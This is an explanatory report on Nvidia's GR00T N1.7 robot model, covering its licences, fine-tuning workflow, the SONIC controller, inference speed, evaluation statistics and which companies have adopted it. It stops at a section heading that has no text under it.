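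*Act with Intent* offers indirect evidence against the claim. Lee and colleagues suspected that models trained by imitation learn which movement comes next without learning what the movement is for. During training, they used a separate VLM to describe the purpose of each short segment of a demonstration. They trained N1.7's action head to reproduce the VLM's internal representation of that purpose from the current image, instruction and joint readings. The robot doesn't need the extra VLM when it runs.

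This raised N1.7's average on Bridge from 64.3 to 84.7 percent. Most of the gain came from one task, putting the aubergine in the basket, where success rose from 36 to 96 percent. The other three tasks improved by 4 to 12 percentage points. On RoboCasa, the average rose from 64.1 to 70.3 percent. Training the model to predict the future instead, without the description of purpose, raised the Bridge average only to 68.0 percent.

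If N1.7 already represented the goal of each step well, teaching it those goals should have helped less. The aubergine task is short (the robot moves one object to one place), so the weakness isn't limited to long tasks.

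## What the licences and access terms allow

Nvidia's permission to use N1.7 in commercial products comes with conditions, and the company has named two different licences for the model.

### Research only, because of the data

In August 2025, when N1.5 was the current version, a developer with the username park10 asked on Nvidia's forum whether they could fine-tune GR00T for industrial robots and sell the result and, if not, how to get permission (*Clarification on GR00T License for Commercial Use*). Nvidia's staff replied that the weights were for research only and that no commercial licence was available because of the licences on the pretraining data: "it's a data issue, not a license choice".

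Many research groups publish robot recordings on condition that nobody uses them commercially. Lawyers disagree about whether this condition extends to a network trained on the recordings, and Nvidia evidently chose to avoid the legal risk. It released all three versions from 2025 under the restrictive Nvidia License, which appears on the model cards *GR00T N1 2B* and *GR00T-N1.6-3B* and on Nvidia's card for N1.5.

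Something must have changed before N1.7, but Nvidia has not explained what. The company announced the commercial licence in its early-access notice without mentioning the data. The addition of human video can't fully explain the change. Even if Nvidia holds every right to that video, adding it doesn't lift the restrictions on recordings already in the collection, and N1.7 probably kept most of the robot data from N1.6.

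Nvidia may have removed a few restricted datasets or negotiated new terms with their owners. The restriction could also have come from data used to train the old Eagle backbone, which would fit the timing, because Nvidia had released the new backbone for commercial use in December 2025. The N1.6 version of the surgical model GR00T-H has a non-commercial licence, while *GR00T-H-N1.7* has the commercial one, and this change is consistent with a problem in the base model. Without the names of the 13 pretraining datasets, outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

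### Apache 2.0 or Nvidia's own licence?

Nvidia's statements about the licence for N1.7 conflict. Nvidia called the model "fully commercially licensable under Apache 2.0" in the README and wrote in its July post that it had released GR00T 1.7 under the same licence. Apache 2.0 is a standard open-source software licence with few conditions. But in the model card, Nvidia places the model under the NVIDIA Open Model License Agreement, which is longer and has more obligations.

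In a Hugging Face discussion titled *License not Apache 2.0*, the user hrayo712 asked Nvidia which of the conflicting statements was correct. An archived copy of the discussion shows no reply.

Apache 2.0 most likely covers the code, and Nvidia's own licence covers the weights. The licence notice at the end of the README is the standard Apache header for source files. On its open-source page, as archived in August 2026, Nvidia lists both licences for the GR00T family without saying what each one covers. For the whole-body controller software, however, Nvidia specifies in a note titled *License* that the source code is under Apache 2.0 and the trained weights are under the NVIDIA Open Model License.

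The model card is the document specifically about the weights, and it still listed Nvidia's licence in August, after the July post. Developers should therefore treat that licence as governing. A company that relied on the July post could argue that Nvidia had publicly offered it Apache terms. That argument would need the legal principle of estoppel, but the licence excludes any further rights "by implication, estoppel or otherwise". Following Nvidia's stricter terms adds little burden and is safe whichever licence applies.

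The apple-moving model for the Unitree G1 has a third licence with a confusingly similar name, the NVIDIA Open Model Agreement. Nvidia (2026) released this licence on 2 April, and its terms are looser.

| Part | Licence | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Code for N1.7 | Apache 2.0 | Public on GitHub |
| Weights of the base model | NVIDIA Open Model License | Public on Hugging Face |
| Backbone, Cosmos-Reason2-2B | NVIDIA Open Model License, with Apache 2.0 as "additional information" | On request |
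| Apple-moving model for the G1 | NVIDIA Open Model Agreement | Hugging Face |

The backbone's card probably lists Apache 2.0 because Nvidia built the backbone from Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct. Under Nvidia's licence, components from other companies keep their own notices and terms, so a developer who redistributes the backbone should preserve Alibaba's notices too.

### Requesting the backbone

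To download Cosmos-Reason2-2B, a user must log in to Hugging Face and agree to give Nvidia contact details. The form, set out in Nvidia's *Cosmos-Reason2* repository, has a checkbox for accepting the licence. By ticking it, users also confirm that they are of legal age in the country where the model will run and have the authority to accept the agreement. An engineer who ticks the box at work may therefore be committing their employer to its terms.

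The backbone was downloaded 876,652 times in a month despite its access gate, according to its model card, Nvidia's *Cosmos Reason2 2B*. The card also gives an address for companies that want to negotiate a custom licence.

Developers need access to the backbone's gated repository even after downloading N1.7, because the software fetches the backbone from there when it loads the model. Loading will therefore fail on a new server without an approved account. The N1.7 download very likely contains the backbone's weights already, since its size of about 6 gigabytes matches 3 billion parameters stored at two bytes each.

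Developers who share fine-tuned versions have dealt with this in two ways. *GR00T N1.7 — flatten_tshirt*, the cloth-handling model, leaves out the backbone, so each user has to request it from Nvidia. The Hugging Face user andrewc76 included the backbone in *GR00T N1.7 Unitree-G1* and put the whole model behind a similar gate. The licence doesn't require this second gate, but the gate makes each recipient accept Nvidia's terms before downloading the files.

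### The conditions in Nvidia's licence

Nvidia (2025) last revised the NVIDIA Open Model License on 24 October 2025. The table compares it with the newer Agreement and with Apache 2.0.

| Subject | NVIDIA Open Model License | NVIDIA Open Model Agreement | Apache 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial use | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Lawsuits that end the permission | Copyright or patent suits over the model | The same, and suits over its outputs | Patent suits, which end only the patent permission |
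| Rules on acceptable use | Nvidia's Trustworthy AI terms | None | None |
| Removing a guardrail | Ends the permission unless the user adds a similar one | No rule | No rule |
| Later changes by Nvidia | Binding if made for legal or regulatory reasons | No such right | No such right |
| "Built on NVIDIA Cosmos" | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Covering claims against the licensor | For any use or distribution | For any use or distribution | Only for a warranty that the distributor chooses to offer |
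| Export rules | Part of the contract | Part of the contract | No clause |

#### Use and ownership

Companies may use, change, copy and sell N1.7 anywhere in the world without paying Nvidia. They own the models they derive from it, though Nvidia keeps its rights in the original. They don't have to publish their versions or their training data. Apache 2.0 is equally permissive on these points.

Nvidia also claims no rights in N1.7's outputs, which are movements. If a robot running N1.7 packs boxes, its owner may keep the recordings and train another model on them. Outputs aren't derived models under the licence, though training on them can require the developer to credit Cosmos.

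*GR00T N1.7 Unitree-G1* was trained on demonstrations from a robot controlled by a version of the earlier N1.6, whose weights have a research-only licence, but the uploader offers the new model under the commercial licence. Before using it in a product, a company should check whether the restrictions on N1.6 also apply to movements that N1.6 produced.

#### Notices and the Cosmos credit

Anyone who distributes N1.7 must include a copy of the licence and a text file with the sentence "Licensed by NVIDIA Corporation under the NVIDIA Open Model License". Apache 2.0 also requires developers to include a copy of the licence, keep existing notices and mark any files they have changed.

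The separate credit, "Built on NVIDIA Cosmos", applies to N1.7 for two independent reasons. The licence defines a "NVIDIA Cosmos Model" as any multimodal model that Nvidia shares under it, not just Nvidia's Cosmos products, and N1.7 qualifies because it takes both images and text. N1.7's backbone is also a Cosmos product.

The duty covers products and services that use the model, models derived from it, and other AI models trained on its outputs. A developer can meet it with one line on a website, in a blog post or in a manual. It is less clear whether the duty applies to a laboratory that fine-tunes N1.7 but doesn't share the result, because the clause mentions creating a derived model but belongs to a list of conditions for redistribution.

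#### Lawsuits

A user who sues anyone, claiming that the model infringes a copyright or patent, loses the licence for that model on the day of filing. Under Apache 2.0, only a patent suit ends any permissions, and it ends only the patent licence.

The difference matters because Nvidia hasn't named its pretraining data. Suppose a retailer uses N1.7 in its warehouses and learns that Nvidia trained the model on the retailer's own videos. If the retailer sues for copyright infringement, it has to stop using N1.7 before a court considers the claim. The licence treats companies under common control as one, so a suit by the retailer's parent company would have the same effect.

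The rule also applies to suits against other users. If a robot maker sues a rival for patent infringement over the rival's version of N1.7, the maker loses its licence to at least that version. The wording leaves some doubt about whether it would also lose its licence to the original.

#### Guardrails and acceptable use

The permission ends automatically if a user disables or weakens a guardrail in the model without adding a similar one suited to the new use. The definition of a guardrail includes technical limits, encryption and authentication as well as safety features.

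Nvidia's documentation for N1.7 doesn't describe a built-in safety filter, so this clause may have little effect at present. But it is worryingly broad. If the software limited how far an arm could move in one step, an engineer who raised that limit for a faster robot might count as removing a guardrail. It would be sensible to record such changes and the protection that replaced the original limits.

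Use of the model must also be consistent with Nvidia's Trustworthy AI terms, a separate document on its website, so the licence does not contain all the rules. Apache 2.0 places no limits on the purpose of use.

#### Changes to the terms

Nvidia describes the licence as perpetual, but it is also revocable. Nvidia may update it at any time to comply with laws and regulations, and users must then accept the new text or stop using the model. Stopping could be difficult for a manufacturer with hundreds of robots in use, because replacing their model would mean collecting data, training and testing again. The permissions in Apache 2.0 are irrevocable, except that a user who sues claiming the software infringes a patent loses the patent licence.

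Nvidia has published versions of the text dated June 2024, April 2025, September 2025 and October 2025. The form for requesting the backbone displays the September version, while Nvidia's website has the October one, so a company should keep a copy of the text it accepted. The revisions don't mean that Nvidia has forced any existing user to accept new terms.

#### Claims, courts and export rules

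The indemnity clause could cost a company the most. If a third party makes a claim against Nvidia because of how a company used or distributed N1.7, the company has to cover Nvidia's losses. The licence sets no cap on this amount and makes no exception for claims that arise partly from a fault in the original model. Under Apache 2.0, a distributor takes on this kind of duty only if it chooses to offer its own customers a warranty.

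Nvidia also provides the model "as is" and does not warrant that it is free of infringement, so permission to use N1.7 commercially does not guarantee that Nvidia has solved the old data problem. If the owner of a dataset sued a robot maker over N1.7, the maker could not rely on Nvidia to pay. The maker might even have to pay for Nvidia as well as itself if the owner sued Nvidia over the maker's robots.

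Disputes go to courts in Santa Clara County, California, under US federal and Delaware law, which makes them more expensive for a company in Europe or Asia. Users must also follow export and sanctions laws, including the US rules on who may receive a technology and for what purpose. These laws apply whether or not a licence mentions them, but Nvidia also makes all its permissions conditional on full compliance. A company that made an illegal shipment could therefore lose its right to use the model as well as be fined.

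### Example: selling robots and sharing the weights

Suppose a start-up fine-tunes N1.7 to pack boxes. It sells robots that run the new model on their own computers, and later posts the weights on Hugging Face. Each robot contains a copy of N1.7 in modified form, so the start-up is distributing the model with every sale. Its main duties are:

1. Before training, someone with authority accepts the licence for the backbone. The start-up also checks its right to use its own recordings, especially if they show customers' workers or premises.
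2. Before the first sale, it tests the complete robot for the work it will do and adds suitable safety mechanisms. It also checks export and sanctions rules for each foreign buyer.
3. With each robot, it supplies Nvidia's licence and the notice file. If the robot also contains Nvidia's code, the start-up adds the Apache licence, keeps the existing notices and marks the files it changed.
4. On its website or in the manual, it writes "Built on NVIDIA Cosmos".
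5. When it posts the weights, it includes the same licence, notice and credit. It may set its own terms for its modifications, but it can't release other users from Nvidia's terms for the original model.
6. While the robots remain in use, it watches for changes to the licence and budgets for the indemnity, probably with insurance. It also takes legal advice before bringing any copyright or patent suit that involves N1.7.

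The first notice rule refers to distributing "the Model", and a fine-tuned version is a "Derivative Model", so the start-up could argue that the rule doesn't cover its version. That argument is weak if the version still contains the frozen parts of the original, and including two text files is easier than arguing the point. The uploader of *GR00T N1.7 Unitree-G1* supplied both files and the Cosmos credit.

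The start-up would have fewer duties if it kept the model on its own server and the robots connected to it. Customers would not receive a copy, so the start-up would not have to supply a licence or notice file. It would still have to credit Cosmos, because that requirement covers services that use the model, and the duties on safety, export and indemnity would still apply.

### Who is responsible for safety

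In the model card, Nvidia makes users responsible for integrating N1.7 safely and for putting guardrails and other safety mechanisms in place before they deploy it. The commercial licence doesn't certify that the model is safe for any particular job.

Nvidia warns more plainly in the backbone's card that mistakes in planning or in interpreting a scene carry "inherent life-safety risks", including collisions and unsafe handling of objects. A wrong output from N1.7 can move a robot's arm into someone's path.

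Nvidia recommends testing by the V-model, an engineering method that pairs each level of design with a test. For a packing robot, engineers might first test whether the model recognises a box and whether the emergency stop cuts power to the motors. Then they would test the assembled robot in its workplace, for instance checking that it stops when a person reaches into the box. Even a robot with a high success rate at packing would need this second test, because it can complete every task and still move dangerously around people.

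If a robot injured a worker, the licence would largely determine who pays as between Nvidia and the manufacturer. Nvidia accepts no liability for damages except where the law requires it, for example after gross negligence, and the manufacturer must indemnify Nvidia against claims the worker brings. The worker hasn't signed the licence, so it can't take away their right to sue Nvidia, the manufacturer or the factory. A court would divide responsibility under local law. Nvidia could then use the indemnity to recover its share of the damages from the manufacturer, if the manufacturer had the money.

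### Is N1.7 open source?

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) maintains the most widely accepted definition of open-source software. Its ten criteria include allowing people to redistribute the software freely, make derived works from it, and use it in any field. The code for N1.7 meets the definition because it is released under Apache 2.0, an OSI-approved licence.

The licence for the weights does not meet the Open Source Initiative's (OSI) definition of open source. It allows redistribution and commercial use, but the Trustworthy AI terms restrict what people may do with the model, and the guardrail clause restricts how they may change it. Nvidia may also impose new terms, which is hard to reconcile with a lasting freedom to use the model. The OSI has not approved the licence, and Nvidia distinguishes it from "Open Source Software" licences in the clause about other companies' components.

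The OSI published a separate definition for AI in 2024. It requires that everyone be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. Developers must also provide the weights, the complete code used to train and run the system, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. They don't have to publish all of the data, but they must describe it fully, including where it came from and how they selected it.

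N1.7 is an "open weights" model rather than open-source AI, because neither its licence nor its data disclosure meets the standard for open-source AI. Nvidia has not named all 13 pretraining datasets or explained how it chose and mixed them, so changing the licence on the weights to Apache 2.0 would not be enough.

Nvidia uses a similar test when it promotes its models. On its open-source page, it calls a model nobody can reproduce "just a licensed black box" and says the GR00T family has published weights, data, training recipes and evaluations. Nvidia has released some GR00T datasets, including the apple demonstrations, but not the pretraining collection, so the base model doesn't pass this test.

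#### A simpler licence for later versions

Nvidia intends to stop using its own licence for GR00T. On 28 May 2026, the Linux Foundation (2026) published OpenMDW-1.1, a licence for AI models and the code, documentation and data that accompany them, and announced that Nvidia would adopt it for future GR00T releases. N1.7 became generally available after this announcement, but in August the model card and Nvidia's open-source page still listed Nvidia's own licence for it. The open-source page already listed OpenMDW-1.1 for Cosmos 3 and Alpamayo.

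OpenMDW-1.1 would remove most of the present licence's troublesome conditions. *For Approval*, the proposal its supporters sent to the OSI in August, compares it to Apache 2.0 and the even shorter MIT licence. Developers who share a model need only keep the licence text and existing notices, and the licence doesn't restrict outputs. One interviewee in TechTarget's *A legal minefield* suggested that Nvidia wanted a licence simple enough that users would stop writing in with questions. The unanswered question about N1.7 is an example of such a question.

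A similar rule on lawsuits would apply under OpenMDW. TechTarget points out that OpenMDW ends a user's rights after a copyright suit as well as a patent suit, while comparable clauses in open-source licences usually cover only patents. The retailer that found its own videos in the training data would therefore still lose its rights under the licence if it sued for copyright infringement.

The OSI has not yet approved OpenMDW-1.1. One participant in the review objected to holding it to a looser standard as an "AI license", and the licence's supporters replied that they wanted the OSI to judge it as an ordinary software licence. Approval would therefore establish that the licence is open source, but not that a model released under it meets the OSI's separate definition for AI. It is also uncertain whether the next GR00T model will use the licence. *Nvidia abre el software de GR00T 2 para robots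 en diciembre* (Maldonado, 2026) reported in November that Nvidia planned to release the weights of GR00T 2 in December but had not yet named their licence.

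## Adapting N1.7 to a particular robot

After accepting the licences and downloading N1.7, a developer usually has to record demonstrations on their robot, convert them to a format the model can read, train the model further and test it before putting it to use. Nvidia's July post goes through these steps for the apple task, using a simulated Unitree G1.

### The apple task, from headset to test

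Before recording training data, the developer chooses the program that keeps the robot balanced. Nvidia uses AGILE, a whole-body controller that suits tasks without walking. Different controllers turn the same gestures into different joint movements, so a model trained on recordings made with one controller may behave badly with another.

A person in a virtual-reality headset then steers the robot's hands. A program called PinkIK calculates the joint angles that bring the hands to the chosen positions, and N1.7 learns to produce those angles, 29 for the body and 14 for the hands at each moment. Nvidia collected 400 successful demonstrations over several sessions. If each lasted as long as a test attempt, about 12 seconds, they total about 80 minutes, though recording them must have taken much longer. Nvidia recommends smooth movements, stable grasps and approaches from varied directions.

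Next, a script converts the recordings to the LeRobot format, Hugging Face's standard layout for robot data. The format has tables of joint readings and commands for every time step, an MP4 video from each camera, and text files describing the contents. Nvidia suggests converting a short trial recording before collecting the full set, because the converter expects the camera images under a particular name. The developer also enters the written instruction at this stage. All 400 demonstrations have the same instruction, so the trained model may well reach for the apple whatever it is told.

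Training takes 20,000 steps on one GPU. The language model stays frozen, while the image encoder, the connecting layers and the action head learn from the demonstrations. The software randomly varies the brightness and colour of the images so that the model depends less on the lighting.

Nvidia's fuller guide to the same task uses eight GPUs, which process 96 examples per step, compared with 12 on a single GPU. Over the same 20,000 steps, the eight GPUs therefore cover 1.92 million examples and the single GPU covers 240,000. The demonstrations contain roughly 240,000 time steps (400 times 600), so training makes about eight passes through the data on eight GPUs and one pass on a single GPU. Nvidia recommends the larger set-up for the best quality. It takes four to eight hours on L40S cards, or 32 to 64 GPU-hours.

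The last step is closed-loop evaluation, in which the model controls the robot and the robot's movements change what the camera sees next. An open-loop test only compares the model's predictions with a recording. One program runs the model and another runs the simulation, and they communicate over a network. According to Nvidia's *Closed-Loop Policy Inference and Evaluation*, the simulator counts a success when the apple presses on the plate with at least 0.5 newtons of force, about the weight of 50 grams, and moves slower than 0.1 metres per second. A rough drop therefore counts as much as a careful placement.

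The model for the simulated task isn't meant for a real G1. Nvidia keeps the simulated and physical versions of the task separate in its course *End-to-End Physical AI With the Unitree G1*, each with its own recordings. It estimates that either version takes three to six hours if the equipment is ready, and developers can save time by using Nvidia's recordings or finished models. Nvidia tested its model for the physical version on a real G1 but published no success rate.

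### What a perfect score from one episode is worth

At the end of the July example, the software prints a success rate of 1.0 based on a single episode. A robot that succeeds only half the time would get the same score in about half of such tests.

A standard way to measure this uncertainty is to find the lowest true success rate *p* that would still give *n* successes in a row one time in twenty:

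pⁿ = 0.05

For one episode, *p* is 0.05, so a perfect score is compatible with a robot that fails 95 percent of the time. For results below 100 percent, the usual margin of error is:

±1.96·√(p(1 − p)/n)

| Episodes | True rate if all succeed | Margin if 80 percent succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | At least 5% | Not applicable |
| 4 | At least 47% | Not applicable |
| 100 | At least 97.0% | ±8 points |
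| 1,000 | At least 99.7% | ±2.5 points |

Nvidia also reports a perfect score from four episodes in its guide, and warns that the rate may fall as the number of trials grows. Its recommended 100 episodes are enough to tell a good model from a mediocre one. With 1,000 episodes, the margin of error is smaller than the 5 to 6 percent by which results vary between training runs, so a developer comparing two methods would learn more by training each again than by running more tests. On a real robot, 1,000 attempts of 12 seconds would take over three hours, not counting the time needed to put the apple back between attempts.

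### Telling the model which number is the elbow

A robot reports its pose as a list of numbers. For the SO-101, a small hobby arm, the first five are arm joints and the sixth is the gripper. A two-armed YAM robot reports 14, of which the seventh and fourteenth are the grippers. Nvidia adds a file called modality.json to the LeRobot format to name these positions and link each video to a camera. Seeed Studio's guide for its own arm, *Fine-tune GR00T N1.7 for reBot Arm and Deploy on Jetson Thor*, uses the file to label the seventh number as the gripper and the two cameras as "front" and "side".

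A separate configuration file specifies which of the named cameras and joints the model uses, how many future steps it predicts, and whether each movement is relative or absolute. The SO-101 configuration uses relative movements for the arm but absolute ones for the gripper, presumably because the gripper's closed position is the same wherever the arm is. Mistakes in these files can be hard to notice. If someone swaps the wrist and the gripper, every list still has the right length, and training may run without an error.

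Every training or test run needs an embodiment tag, a label that connects the command to the right configuration. Developers can use the base model zero-shot with the tag for the DROID arm, which was part of the pretraining. The UNITREE_G1 tag has a ready-made configuration but requires a fine-tuned model. For an unlisted robot, developers use NEW_EMBODIMENT and write the configuration themselves.

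Nvidia's April post lists UNITREE_G1 among the "pre-registered" embodiments, which means only that the software already has the robot's layout. According to *GR00T N1.7 Unitree-G1*, the base model succeeds about 0 percent of the time under that tag. After fine-tuning, the uploader's version picked up an apple, walked to the left and put it on a plate in seven of ten simulated attempts. With so few attempts, the true rate could be from about 35 to 93 percent.

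The choice of tag also depends on how the robot is controlled. The July example uses NEW_EMBODIMENT for the G1, even though the G1 has its own tag, because the example has its own layout of joints and controller inputs. Even a familiar robot may need new demonstrations if its control system changes. An unfamiliar robot always needs them, to train its encoder and decoder and to give the model examples of what its hands and cameras can do.

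### SONIC: from 64 numbers to a walking robot

AGILE is enough for a robot that stands still. Nvidia offers the SONIC controller for tasks in which the G1 walks, crouches or uses its feet. SONIC is the only controller with which Nvidia supports the complete process of recording data, fine-tuning N1.7 and running it on a G1.

In *SONIC*, Luo, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained the controller to imitate recorded human movement. They removed movements that the G1 couldn't perform from about 700 hours of motion capture, which left 611 hours. In simulation, they rewarded the controller for staying close to each recorded pose and penalised jerky or unstable movement. The largest version has 42 million parameters, far fewer than N1.7, but training it took seven days on 128 GPUs. On a real G1, the controller completed 123 of 124 test motions. The average position error was 22 millimetres for the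 upper body and 54 millimetres for the feet, so precise steps are harder for it than precise reaches.

SONIC accepts movements in different forms, such as robot joint angles or a person's full-body pose from a headset and trackers. A separate encoder for each form converts it into the same kind of 64-number code. During training, the researchers penalised differences between the codes for the same movement, so a human step and its robot equivalent have similar codes. A decoder then uses the code and the robot's recent joint positions, speeds and tilt to calculate a target for every joint in the body.

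N1.7 learns to predict these codes. For each time step, it outputs 78 numbers: 64 for the code and seven for the joints of each hand. It produces 40 steps at a time and runs 2.5 times a second, while SONIC sends joint commands 50 times a second (Nvidia's *VLA Workflow*). If the robot starts to tip between two predictions, SONIC can react within a fiftieth of a second because it reads the body's state itself.

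Luo and colleagues tested the combination on a real G1, but with the older N1.5. In the hardest task, the robot picked up a drink can, walked to a bin, stepped on the pedal to open the lid and threw the can in. It succeeded in six of ten attempts. When they trained N1.5 to predict explicit body poses instead of codes, it never succeeded. They report an average success rate of 75 percent over five tasks, but one of those, moving an apple to a plate, used a simpler interface and scored 90 percent. The other four used the 78-number format and averaged 71 percent. These results are good evidence for the codes, but they don't show how well N1.7 performs.

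The dependence on SONIC can cause compatibility problems. Nvidia has released three versions of the controller for the G1, and its *GEAR-SONIC* warns users not to combine an encoder from one with a decoder from another. Similarly, an N1.7 model trained on the codes of one version can't be expected to work with another. Starting a movement can also be difficult. *GR00T-N1.7 × GEAR-SONIC* fine-tuned N1.7 to perform movements on request, but kicking, jumping on one leg, and walking and turning didn't start from rest. The developer had to replay recorded codes to get the robot moving before handing control to N1.7.

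For a new task with SONIC, Nvidia recommends at least 50 to 100 demonstrations, 20,000 training steps and four or more GPUs.

### Memory and speed

N1.7 needs a GPU with at least 16 GB of memory to run, and Nvidia recommends 40 GB or more for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning needs more because the software stores the weights, intermediate results and, for each parameter it updates, information on how to change it. Freezing part of the model therefore saves memory. *gr00t ffw sg2 finetune*, a Korean guide for another robot, suggests a trial run of one step with one example to see whether a 24 GB card is enough.

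Nvidia measured how many predictions the model makes per second with one camera and four denoising steps. The optimised figures use TensorRT.

| Processor | Unoptimised | Optimised |
|---|---|---|
| H100, data centre | 11.7 | 35.9 |
| L40, data centre | 7.8 | 26.0 |
| Jetson Thor, robot computer | 6.9 | 10.7 |
| Jetson Orin, older robot computer | 2.9 | 4.6 |

Jetson AI Lab later reached 25.1 predictions a second on Thor by storing most of the network in four- and eight-bit numbers and reusing calculations that stay the same across the four passes of the action head. The optimised model succeeded at tasks about as often as the unoptimised one.

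To get this speed, developers have to apply a patch to Nvidia's code and rebuild the optimised files for each type of processor. They also have to write their own server, because the one supplied with N1.7 can't load those files. With the supplied server, the model runs at its unoptimised speed, about 8 predictions a second in the lab's tests.

### How 10 predictions a second drive 30 movements

A robot arm may need 30 commands a second, while Thor makes only about 10 predictions. The gap is manageable because each prediction is a whole action chunk:

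30 movements per second / 10 predictions per second = 3 movements per prediction

The software requests the next chunk while the robot is still carrying out the current one, so that the robot doesn't stop and start. Suppose the camera takes an image at time zero and the prediction takes 0.1 seconds. By the time the chunk arrives, its first three movements are out of date, so the robot skips them and carries out the fourth, fifth and sixth. Meanwhile the model works on the next image, and the new chunk arrives just as the sixth movement ends.

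The robot therefore needs six movements from each chunk, and N1.7 commonly predicts 16 or 40. With Orin, it needs about 13 at the same 30 movements a second, which fits into a chunk of 16. At 50 movements a second it would need about 22, so the developer would have to train with longer chunks. Nvidia's *VLA Inference* describes how the software for SONIC skips outdated movements in this way, with each chunk of 40 having to supply 20 movements before the next one arrives.

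Longer chunks keep the arm moving but don't make it react faster. In this example, each movement is based on an image 0.1 to 0.2 seconds old on Thor, and sometimes more than 0.4 seconds old on Orin. Extra cameras and a slow network add to the delay. The simulation in Nvidia's sample test code waits for the model's output, so a model can score well there and still be too slow for a real robot.

### An SO-101 arm for $70

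Fine-tuning can cost much less than the eight-GPU set-up suggests. In July 2026, a group called Robocurve adapted N1.7 to the SO-101 in about 11.5 hours on one rented H100, for about $70. The whole project cost about $130, including a comparison of settings and two failed attempts, according to Robocurve's model card, *GR00T N1.7*.

Robocurve used public demonstrations rather than recording its own. It searched 1,220 datasets for SO-101 recordings with a front camera and a wrist camera, and kept 39 datasets with 2,242 episodes. It then froze the entire original model and trained added weights in the action head, equal to 1.73 percent of the parameters.

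On 112 held-out episodes, the flow-matching loss fell from 1.129 to 0.0273. A network that always predicted zero would score about the starting value, since the random noise alone contributes 1. The model clearly learned to predict how people steer this arm, but Robocurve had not run it on an arm or in simulation, so its success rate at tasks is unknown. The $70 paid for a trained model, and a developer would still have to buy an arm and spend time on trials.

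### Common failures and their remedies

When the apple-moving model performs badly, Nvidia first suspects too few or poor demonstrations, then a chunk length that differs between training and use. *GR00T N1.7 Unitree-G1* describes a test that crashed at the first step because one file set the chunk length to 40 steps and another set it to 50. The model had been trained on chunks of 50, so correcting the wrong number fixed the problem without retraining. Nvidia's warning that the length can't change after training still applies to developers who want a different chunk length.

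The learning rate caused trouble in both of Robocurve's projects. For the SO-101, a rate of 0.0006 gave the best results after 250 steps, but training broke down around step 2,500 and produced invalid numbers. Training ran to completion at half that rate. For a two-armed YAM robot, described in another card titled *GR00T N1.7*, a rate of 0.0004 failed to train the model, while 0.0001 worked. A short trial is therefore a poor guide to the right setting, and lower rates are safer.

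Other faults produce an error message and have simple remedies.

| Symptom | Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The simulator expects 23 numbers and receives 50 | The test uses the recording set-up, which takes hand positions | Choose the version of the G1 that takes joint angles |
| Videos don't load reliably | They are in the AV1 format | Convert them to H.264 |
| The backbone is "not found" | The user hasn't accepted its licence, or the login has expired | Accept the licence and log in again |
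| The installation on Thor can't read a zip file | Git LFS, which downloads large files, was missing | Install it and fetch the files again |

Software updates can also break a working system. Nvidia's *Unitree G1 Static Apple-to-Plate Task* specifies an exact version of the N1.7 code, because a newer server may not work with the simulator's older client. Training scripts written for N1.6 may need small edits because some command options have new names and formats, although Nvidia called N1.7 a "drop-in swap" for N1.6.

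Failures that produce no error message are the hardest to diagnose. In *Physical Modelling of sim2real SO101 Arm Project*, a thread on Nvidia's forum, a developer reported that a GR00T model never put a vial into a rack with a real SO-101. According to a reply in the Hugging Face thread of the same name, success improved when the developer arranged the rack, vial and mat more like the training scene. This suggests the model had learned one particular layout, and the natural remedy would be demonstrations with the objects in more varied positions.

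The rest of the system is worth checking before recording more data. Nvidia's server can replay the commands from a demonstration without using the model. If the robot still fails with the objects placed as they were in the recording, the fault is probably in the configuration or the controller, and more training won't fix it.

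## Who adopted N1.7, and the arrival of GR00T 2

A month before the public could download N1.7, Nvidia named companies that were adopting it. This list is the weakest evidence of use, because Nvidia chose both the names and the wording. A statement from an adopting company is stronger evidence, and a published model that other people can run is stronger still. The strongest evidence would be results from a robot running N1.7 at a customer's site, but no company appears to have published any by early December 2026.

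### The four companies that Nvidia named

In March, Nvidia wrote that Humanoid, LG Electronics, NEURA and Noble Machines were adopting N1.7 "to scale humanoid robot deployment".

Humanoid, a British company founded in 2024, confirmed that it was adopting N1.7 alongside Nvidia's simulators and onboard computers, according to Robotics 24/7's *NVIDIA GTC 2026*. Humanoid also has its own AI system, KinetIQ, so its engineers could be using N1.7 as anything from the robot's main controller to a model for comparison.

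In a post on 16 April 2026, Humanoid reported a test of its wheeled robot, HMND 01 Alpha, at a Siemens electronics factory in Erlangen, Germany. The robot picked up containers, carried them and set them down for human workers. It moved 60 containers an hour, ran for more than eight hours, and succeeded in over 90 percent of its attempts to pick up and place a container. At a 90 percent success rate, moving 60 containers would take about 67 attempts, so the robot or a worker would have to correct nearly seven failures an hour.

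Nothing in Humanoid's account of the test suggests that the robot ran on N1.7. The company credits Nvidia's Jetson Thor computer, two Nvidia simulation tools and KinetIQ, and doesn't mention GR00T. The post also appeared a day before Nvidia released N1.7's weights, though Humanoid may have had an early copy.

LG's commitment is harder to follow because the wording kept changing. In March, Nvidia said LG was "adopting" N1.7. In June, when announcing an AI factory with the LG Group, Nvidia said LG was "exploring using" GR00T for its home robots and modular robots. On 13 August, the two companies signed a memorandum of understanding, and LG announced a two-legged humanoid built with Isaac GR00T, which it plans to unveil in the first quarter of 2027 (GamesBeat's *LG moves ahead on next-generation walking humanoid robot with Nvidia tech*). LG didn't specify the GR00T version in the announcement,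 and it could have switched to a newer model than N1.7 by the unveiling.

LG plans to put a second robot, the wheeled CLOiD, to work at its washing machine plant in Tennessee by the end of 2026 (The Next Web, 2026). In that report, the Nvidia parts, including the GR00T model, belong to the humanoid, so the Tennessee trial may not involve GR00T. CLOiD robots are practising cleaning, stacking and assembling parts in a replica home and a mock-up of the plant (AAP's *LG ELECTRONICS ACCELERATES ROBOTICS COLLABORATION WITH NVIDIA*). LG intends to use recordings of this practice for robot learning, which would give it the data that fine-tuning requires.

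For NEURA and Noble Machines there is only Nvidia's word. Nvidia named no robot, task or result for either company.

| Company | Confirmed by the company | Robot | Published result with N1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | Yes | Not specified | None known |
| LG Electronics | Yes, for GR00T without a version | Two-legged humanoid, due in early 2027 | None known |
| NEURA | No statement known | Not specified | None known |
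| Noble Machines | No statement known | Not specified | None known |

### Longer lists that don't concern the model

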